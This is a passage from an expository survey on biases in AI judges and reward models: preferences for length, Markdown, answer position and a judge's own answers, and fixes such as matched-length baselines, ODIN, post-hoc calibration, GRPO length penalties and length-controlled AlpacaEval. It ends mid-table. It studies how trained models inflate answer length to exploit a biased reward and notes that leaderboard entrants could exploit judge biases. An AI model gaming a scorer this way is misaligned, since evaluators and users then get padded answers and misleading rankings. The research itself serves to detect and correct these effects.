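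They call a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for *E* lies above 5 verdicts in 100. By this rule, all five of their 2026 judges were biased when the better answer was padded: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The judges' verdicts shifted against the padded answer despite instructions to ignore length.

It is debatable whether penalizing the padded answer is an error. The two answers differed only in clarity and coherence, and padding makes a clear answer less clear, so a careful person might also prefer the other one after the edit. Telling a fair penalty from an excessive one would require people to judge the edited pairs, and Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks of their own. The test does establish that the direction of the effect has changed since GPT-3.5 Turbo.

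Each way of padding an answer also has drawbacks. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences, which adds no new content and works in any language. But repetition is an obvious fault, and a judge that detects it may still reward fluent elaboration. Padding written by a language model is closer to what verbose models produce, but it may add a useful explanation or make the original less clear. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students compared 250 padded answers with their originals to check whether the padding had changed their quality. Three students rated each pair.

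### Separating information from length

Real long answers usually do contain more. When Hu and colleagues split the win rate into desirability and information mass, they assumed that the quality a judge *e* perceives in an answer *z* to a prompt *x* depends on the sum of the two:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

*D* stands for desirability and *H* for information mass. Information mass is estimated by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer contains that the question does not already determine.

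To vary desirability alone, the researchers prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. Each type lost to the ordinary answers well over half the time. Asking for logical or relevant answers had the opposite effect. With a prompt a few lines long that asked for detail, relevance and logic together, GPT-4 beat its own ordinary answers in 70.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval questions. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's average win rate against GPT-4 over six sets of questions from 13.9% to 37.4%. Both gains came without retraining either model.

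The experiments support the view that both parts matter, but they do not test whether the parts add up as in the formula. Desirability is also not measured separately, so when a long, information-rich answer loses, one can always conclude afterwards that it was less desirable. This makes the decomposition hard to refute.

Their remedy does not depend on the formula. In AlpacaEval every answer meets the same baseline answer, however long or short that is. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with the baseline from its own band. They call the result AdapAlpaca. They also collected human verdicts on the same comparisons:

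| GPT-4's instructions | Judge, usual baseline | People, usual baseline | Judge, matched length | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

With matched lengths, the judge's win rates are within about one point of people's, compared with three to five points otherwise. The elaborate prompt loses more than half of its advantage, but not all of it. The table also shows that people's preferences were similar to the judge's, though people favored concise answers even less than GPT-4 did. However, three sets of answers from a single model are limited evidence, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was both judge and baseline.

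Despite the close agreement, matching has a drawback, because part of a good answer is being the right length. In one of the paper's examples, which asks whether a rude tweet is offensive, GPT-4 wrote several hundred words and people preferred the short baseline answer. When the baseline is equally long-winded, the model is no longer penalized for rambling. The matched test measures how well a model uses a given number of words, and checking whether it chose a sensible number requires another test. Hu and colleagues also note that stretching or shrinking an answer to fit a band may change its quality.

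### Formatting and order

Soumik also tested formatting, which can be changed while keeping the content almost constant. He presented 50 answers in both plain prose and Markdown, the markup that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting had a larger effect than padding for every judge except Llama.

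Headings and lists may be easier to read. To check, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs without knowing the judges' verdicts. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro picked Markdown 97% of the time and Claude 83%. Two annotators can't settle what readers in general prefer, but Gemini Pro's 40-point gap from them is hard to attribute to sampling error.

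The preference for Markdown was also much stronger in some subjects. On mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini Pro chose Markdown every time. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability for technical answers. If so, part of the preference for Markdown in those answers is justified, but the 30 pairs that people rated are too few to estimate how much.

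Position seems the easiest of these features to test, since swapping two answers leaves their wording unchanged. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and found almost no preference for either slot, at most 0.04. But judges can easily call identical answers a tie, so this test rarely forces a choice. Norman and colleagues showed judges real pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had looked neutral on identical answers, was off by 0.125, so one slot won about five times in eight. Across the 21 judges, the figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B.

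A judge with an average position bias of zero can still be very sensitive to order, because it may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Soumik had judges compare 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so roughly one verdict in six depended on the order. Repeating a question in the same order would not have revealed this. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest position bias of all the judges, it gave almost exactly the same verdicts.

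The order of the answers affects recent judges less. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026. An emotional tone or an invented citation, however, still affects the 2026 judges about as much as it affected the older ones.

Position bias has also returned in a new kind of judge. Typed decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, which makes them about 37 times cheaper than ordinary AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight, and all were biased by position. The worst changed 24 verdicts in 100. Most are ordinary language models that developers have retrained to output probabilities. An evaluator who switches to one to save money can't assume it has kept the strengths of the original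 model.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

An AI judge that often prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It counts a verdict for the judge's own answer as self-preference if the other models do not support it. The paper acknowledges that these three models may also have weaknesses.

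The best evidence that a judge model favours its own answers comes from cases where it picks its own answer over a better one, but some of these picks may be due to chance. The judge got these questions wrong, so it may be unable to recognise the right answer and choose more or less at random. It would then sometimes pick its own answer even without a bias toward it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the missing control. They take a question on which the judge gave a worse answer than a reference model did. They then find another model whose answer was also worse than the reference, and put it in place of the judge's own. The quantity of interest is

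$$\text{favouritism} = P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for other model's worse answer})$$

Both terms include the judge's errors from misreading the question, but only the first can include favouritism towards its own answers. For example, a judge might vote for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time. Earlier studies would have reported the 40%, while the control subtracts the 36% and leaves 4 percentage points.

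The actual reductions were about that large. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also occurred when the wrong answer was another model's. The remaining self-preference varied. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answers 33.5% of the time, but after the control it slightly preferred others' answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own worse answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 percentage points of that remained after the control. More self-preference tended to remain in larger models. Self-preference therefore seems to be real in some judges, but much smaller than earlier estimates.

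The control is good but imperfect, because two answers that both lose to the reference may not be equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter matching, for example keeping only pairs in which both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar results. For open-ended tasks, they used other AI models to determine which answer was "worse". The judges being tested were mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 generation.

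*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* uses newer judges and removes writing style from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this thirty times. The same ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Since the models wrote no prose, no judge could recognise its own phrasing, although each model did make characteristic choices.

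Several judges gave their own selections higher marks. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

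The team then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge that each selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The label was true half the time. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own" than when labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Most judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. When the team repeated the test with written research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score, so the label does not raise scores on every measure.

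The blind result is less general than the labelled one because the experiment removed style, which is the most likely way for a judge to recognise its own work. Judges may therefore still favour their own prose. Evaluators can more easily address the effect of labels by leaving out the author's name, and they should be especially wary of procedures that tell a model it wrote the draft it is grading.

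### Remedies that change the prompt or repeat the question

If a judge is biased, the cheapest response is to ask it differently. Soumik compared nine ways of asking, counting a plain request for a verdict as one. The others included:

- asking twice with the answers swapped and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict,
- scoring both answers against a rubric of five criteria before giving a verdict,
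- reasoning step by step before giving a verdict,
- combining the rubric, the reasoning and the swap.

The rest used repeated votes, several judges, a reference answer or a larger combination. Soumik measured success as agreement with human verdicts on the 400 MT-Bench pairs. The table shows this agreement alongside the preference for the longer answer on the padded pairs.

| Judge | Agreement, plain | Agreement, combined | Length preference, plain | Length preference, step by step | Length preference, combined |
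|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, whose gains are too large to be explained by chance across many statistical comparisons. Llama's gain is less certain. No method made a detectable difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, though a sample of 400 is too small to detect an improvement of less than four or five points. Gemini Flash with the combined method was best overall and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

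Better agreement with people did not mean less length bias. Both step-by-step reasoning and the combined method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly preferring them. The number of padded pairs is small, but the consistency is worrying because an evaluator who checked only agreement with people would have missed the increase in bias. Part of the gain in agreement may even arise because people also prefer long answers. Soumik found no method that reduced length bias across all the judges.

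Step-by-step reasoning reduced formatting bias somewhat more, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. The remaining preference is still strong, and Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before the judge sees them. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had no reliable effect on self-preference, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more when they used it.

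Swapping the positions of the two answers, the standard precaution against position bias, did no harm on MT-Bench. But it lowered every judge's accuracy on 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The drop ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini Flash to 11.1 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar drops from 73.4% to 62.3% when it judges each item in both orders, because an answer that changes with the order is recorded as a tie. Every LLMBar item has a right answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right in both orders on 62 items in 100, wrong in both on 16, and changes its answer with the order on the other 22. If it judges each item once, in a random order, it gets about half of those 22 right and scores about 73. If it judges each item twice, those 22 become ties and it scores 62.

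In this example, asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, exposed verdicts that were due to luck and did not make the judge worse. Treating those verdicts as ties is a problem for an evaluator who needs a decision on every item, but one who wants a win rate can give each answer half a point, which cancels out the position effect. Where there is a definite right answer, reasoning step by step helped some judges more than asking twice did. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

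### From a biased verdict to a wrong ranking

An experiment with edited pairs measures the effect of length or layout only on those pairs. The effect on a leaderboard also depends on how often real comparisons are close enough for length or layout to decide them. A score of +0.40, without ties, means that the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, 20 points more than it should. A model whose answers are always longer would then gain about 4 points of win rate if one comparison in five is that close, and 12 points if three in five are. The padding tests don't measure this share, which is probably largest between the leading models, where the order matters most.

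Ordinary comparisons give a rough idea of how much more often AI judges choose longer answers than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, reports that twelve AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, while people chose it 60.2% of the time. People therefore share most of the judges' preference for longer answers, whether because those answers were better or because people overrate length too.

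*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect on rankings directly. It tests fifteen judges on a controlled benchmark where the correct order is known. For the more biased judges, which included Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini models, the strength ratings computed from their verdicts correlated with verbosity at 0.22 to 0.49, so their rankings partly reflected presentation. For the biased judges that were otherwise competent, adding a verbosity term to the calculation recovered the correct top places. For the strongest judges, it changed little and occasionally made the results slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.8 identified all the top entries with or without the term.

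## Training experiments: what happens when a length-biased score becomes the target

Training experiments directly measure how a language model changes when it is trained to raise a length-biased score. Tests on finished answers can show that a scorer overrates length, but not how training on its scores will change the model. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point.

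### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both good and deliberately poor replies. Training made the answers longer on all three datasets, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments).

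To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Suppose answers of about 110 tokens score 0.3 and answers of about 230 tokens score 1.1, both before and after training. A model that moves from the first band to the second gains 0.8 in reward without writing any better at either length. The average gain within bands is the part of the rise that length does not explain.

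On WebGPT, the score gain within length bands was 2% of the total gain. That figure is uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share was 15%, so by either estimate most of the gain came from longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

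$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

*L* is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model:

| Preferences | Tokens before training | Tokens after, reward model | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
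|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. The longest of every eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the formula won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD fell almost to 50%.

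Training for length may therefore have made the answers somewhat better, or at least more appealing. The experiment mainly suggests that the reward models had taught the language models little besides length. Showing this required training the same model twice with different rewards, so testing a fixed judge would not have been enough.

### How a slight preference grows

In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification by following individual pairs through the reward model's training. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed similar. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and the model learned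 it from data that only slightly favored longer answers.

The natural remedy is to balance the data, so the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured long answers.

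Changes to the reinforcement learning stage had less effect. A length penalty prevented training from raising the reward on two of the three datasets. The other changes often made answers shorter than ordinary training did, but never as short as they were before training.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tackles the problem in the reward model itself. Its reward model outputs two numbers, a quality score *r_Q* and a length score *r_L*, and learns to predict people's preferences from their sum. Training also minimises

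$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation. The first term pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length, and the second pushes the length score to follow length closely. A further term discourages the two scores from drawing on the same internal features. Before using the reward model to train a language model, the developer discards the length score.

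On a test set of human preferences, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have been nearly as accurate as the original reward model.

The separation was less complete than the correlation suggests. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one, so the repaired model was still wrong on more than half of the second group. One possible reason is that *ODIN* measures the correlation across answers to many prompts, whereas each choice is between answers to the same prompt. If answers to prompts that call for long responses tend to get low scores, reward can rise with length within each prompt and still show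 no correlation overall.

Language models trained on the quality score still did better. The researchers trained many versions of Vicuna-7B under different settings and compared GPT-4's judgments on models whose answers were about equally long. At about 210 tokens and above, training on the quality score gave better results than training on an ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward had a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students compared the best models at three matched lengths and also preferred those trained on the quality score, by a wider margin at greater lengths. This is good evidence for the method, though the students rated answers to only 60 prompts at each length.

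### Subtracting the average reward at each length

An existing reward model can also be corrected without retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

They also assume that long and short answers are equally good on average. The average reward at a given length then reveals the bonus, apart from a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. Take six invented answers:

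| Answer | Words | Reward | Average reward at that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| D | 300 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| E | 300 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| F | 300 | 5 | 4 | +1 |

E leads C by a point before the correction and trails by a point afterwards, because C is good compared with other short answers, while E is only average among long ones.

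Real answers rarely have exactly the same length, so Huang and colleagues estimate the average by local regression. For each answer, the software takes the answers closest to it in length, gives the closest ones the most weight, fits a straight line and uses the line to estimate the expected reward. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line. In the example, a line through the two averages gives 3 at 200 words, so a 200-word answer would lose 3 points. Correcting 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

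The subtraction is valid only if the second assumption holds. If the 300-word answers score two points higher because they are more complete, the table looks the same, but the subtraction removes real quality.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character before the regression raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. Regression alone raised it by 2.93 points, and the penalty alone by a little over 2. Regression lowered the accuracy of five models, by about a point at worst.

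RewardBench favours this kind of correction, because the shorter answer is the right one 60% of the time. When the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the estimated length bonus, which should tilt the rewards towards short answers, the average gain rose slightly, to 3.14 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how often the right answer in RewardBench is the shorter one.

Their training experiment is more informative. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five answers from a language model, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for direct preference optimisation. Two of the four combinations they tried are shown here. The win rates are from AlpacaEval, with its length adjustment.

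| | Before training | Original reward | Fixed length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, adjusted win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, characters per answer | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of eight benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, adjusted win rate | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, characters per answer | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |
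| Gemma 2 9B, average of eight benchmarks | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

Correcting the reward kept the answers shorter and raised the adjusted win rate. For Llama, the simple penalty achieved most of this. Scores on the eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, fell after every kind of training, but by less when the reward was corrected. The multitask model predicts a loss of abilities that the reward does not measure, though training can also damage such abilities in other ways. Huang and colleagues suspect that Gemma lost more because its training used larger steps.

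### Larger reward models and more data

A reward model may also rely less on length if it is trained on more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using users' votes as preferences. The reward models' choices tended to correlate less with length as the models and the data grew, but they still correlated with it more than the users' votes did, so even the largest reward model relied on length too much.

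Early in training, the reward model picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, the 82% figure stayed roughly level while the 57% figure rose slowly. This fits Singhal and colleagues' finding, from much smaller datasets, that a reward model learns the length pattern first and the exceptions later, if the data contains enough of them.

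The change also affected which answers the reward models selected. Wang and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The selected answers got shorter as the reward models were trained further, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model selected shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Whether the chosen answers also got better depended on the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until the reward model had seen about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, the largest reward model did best at 0.6 million. A developer who used AlpacaEval to decide when to stop training would have stopped early and kept a reward model that relied more on length than later versions did.

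### Length under current training methods

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on prompts from arena users, using a recent Skywork reward model.

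The smaller, 4-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, and its answers there grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. The larger model's answers also doubled in length, but it improved on both benchmarks. Length growth therefore occurs beyond the reward models of 2023, and it can accompany either better or worse length-adjusted results.

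When Li and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the answers quickly became shorter and the original reward fell, whichever penalty they tried. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. A 1,200-token answer with a reward of 0.6 then scores zero, while a one-line answer with a reward of 0.1 keeps nearly all of it, so the model can raise its score by writing almost nothing. Huang and colleagues had better results with a similar penalty, perhaps because their method chose among existing answers, so training could not keep moving towards shorter ones.

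Li and colleagues multiply instead of subtracting:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here *ℓ* is the answer's length, *ℓ̄* is the average length in its group, and *α* sets the strength of the length penalty. With *α* at one third, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%, while a reward of zero stays at zero at any length. In the example the average is about 600 tokens, so the long answer gets a reward of 0.36 and the one-line answer gets 0.1.

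With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with 1,377 tokens per answer, and its adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 44.1%. The extra thousand tokens from ordinary training had brought no benefit, even when the judge scored the unadjusted answers. In these chat experiments, *α* was only 0.00133, which lowers the reward for an average answer by about 0.1%. Such a small cut can matter because GRPO magnifies small differences when all answers in a group have nearly the same reward.

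Longer answers after training do not by themselves prove that the scorer is biased. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained one model on problems with checkable answers, and its answers grew longer with two datasets together but became much shorter with only one of them. The paper also points to the training algorithm, because GRPO averages an answer's loss over its tokens, which gives a long bad answer a weaker correction per token than a short one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank answers almost to nothing. Rewarding the reasoning against a rubric made them keep growing until the researchers added a length penalty.

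Singhal, Huang, Li and their colleagues trained language models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are far larger, and how strongly they respond to a length-biased reward is unknown.

### Repairs that overshoot

Developers of several newer reward models curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested four of these models and one older model on school mathematics. For each question, it used a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477. An unbiased reward model would rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The older model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. In several of the newer models, the curation had replaced this bias with its opposite. They ranked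 the correct answer above the wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

The Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used was among the five. A developer who knew only that such models can penalise wordiness in mathematics would hardly have expected training with one of them to double the length of chat answers. A fixed test covers only the questions and edits its designers chose, so it can miss changes that raise the score on the prompts used in training.

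*One Bias After Another* also tries a fix inside the reward model. The researchers average the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, separately for wordy correct answers and concise ones. They use the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with wordiness, and remove the activations' component along that direction before the model computes its reward. This significantly reduced the bias in both kinds of reward model without lowering accuracy.

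The same technique reduced the penalty on expressions of uncertainty, but it did not work well on flattery or on a preference for particular models' writing styles. The researchers suggest a plausible explanation: such features are correlated with quality and with each other, so suppressing one may make the reward model rely more on another. They did not show this happening, though their experiments did document a shift from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

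## Regression adjustment of an AI judge's score: length-controlled AlpacaEval

An evaluator who uses a commercial model as a judge can't retrain it or change its internal activations, as developers who own a reward model can, and so has to correct its verdicts afterwards. The best-known correction of this kind is length control on AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published in April 2024. It uses a regression to estimate how much length affected the judge's verdicts, then predicts what they would have been if both answers had been equally long.

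### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers released in 2023. Its 805 instructions come from existing datasets, and the researchers chose them to resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo. The model under test answers each instruction, and an AI judge compares the answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The software shows the judge the two answers in random order, so position bias should average out.

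The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both. The judge now outputs a single token, and the software records the probability of each choice instead of a win or loss. According to the documentation, these two changes unexpectedly reduced the judge's length bias. A full run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10.

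The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. They had collected four crowd workers' verdicts on each of about 650 instructions. When the answers differed by more than 30 characters, people preferred the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the workers' majority verdict 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three (65.7%).

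A judge that ignored length might therefore have agreed less with the human labels. The designers suspected the labels were at fault, because their crowd workers tended to favor style over factual accuracy. This mattered less while AlpacaEval was a development tool. Dubois and colleagues report that after it became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could have exploited human biases.

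### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry formula

Dubois and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry formula and add a term for length and a term for the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

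The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), turns any number *u* into a probability. *θ_m* and *θ_b* are the strengths of the model and the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and dividing by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. If the judge penalized long answers, *φ* would be negative and the same method would raise a wordy model's score.

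The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and flattens toward 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. A few extra sentences can therefore matter a good deal when the answers are about equally long, but hardly matter when one is already far longer.

In the last term, *γ_x* represents how difficult instruction *x* is for the baseline, and the *ψ* terms let that difficulty affect different models differently. A baseline might be much better at programming than at other tasks. Including this term makes the estimates more precise by accounting for variation unrelated to length.

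The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose that on a typical instruction the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.21, which the logistic function converts to a raw win rate of 55%. Without the length term the sum is −0.4, which gives a controlled win rate of 40%, the regression's prediction for answers of equal length.

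The tanh also limits how much padding can raise the win rate. In this example, an answer two standard deviations longer would win 59% of the time, and no amount of extra length would raise that above 60%.

The formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because all three terms are zero. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so a score of 40% becomes 60%. These properties allow the adjusted score to be read as a win rate, and they let the software estimate how any two models on the leaderboard would do against each other, even though each was compared only with the baseline.

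A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time, first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. The software then keeps those difficulties fixed and fits the other three numbers separately for each model, using the 805 verdicts on that model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the published scores of the others unchanged.

Fitting each model separately also makes *φ* depend on how the difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's varies across instructions. If a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every instruction, the length term would barely vary, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's strength. Much of what the model gained by padding every answer could then remain in the controlled score.

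### What happened to the scores

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent for four of these models.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
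|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
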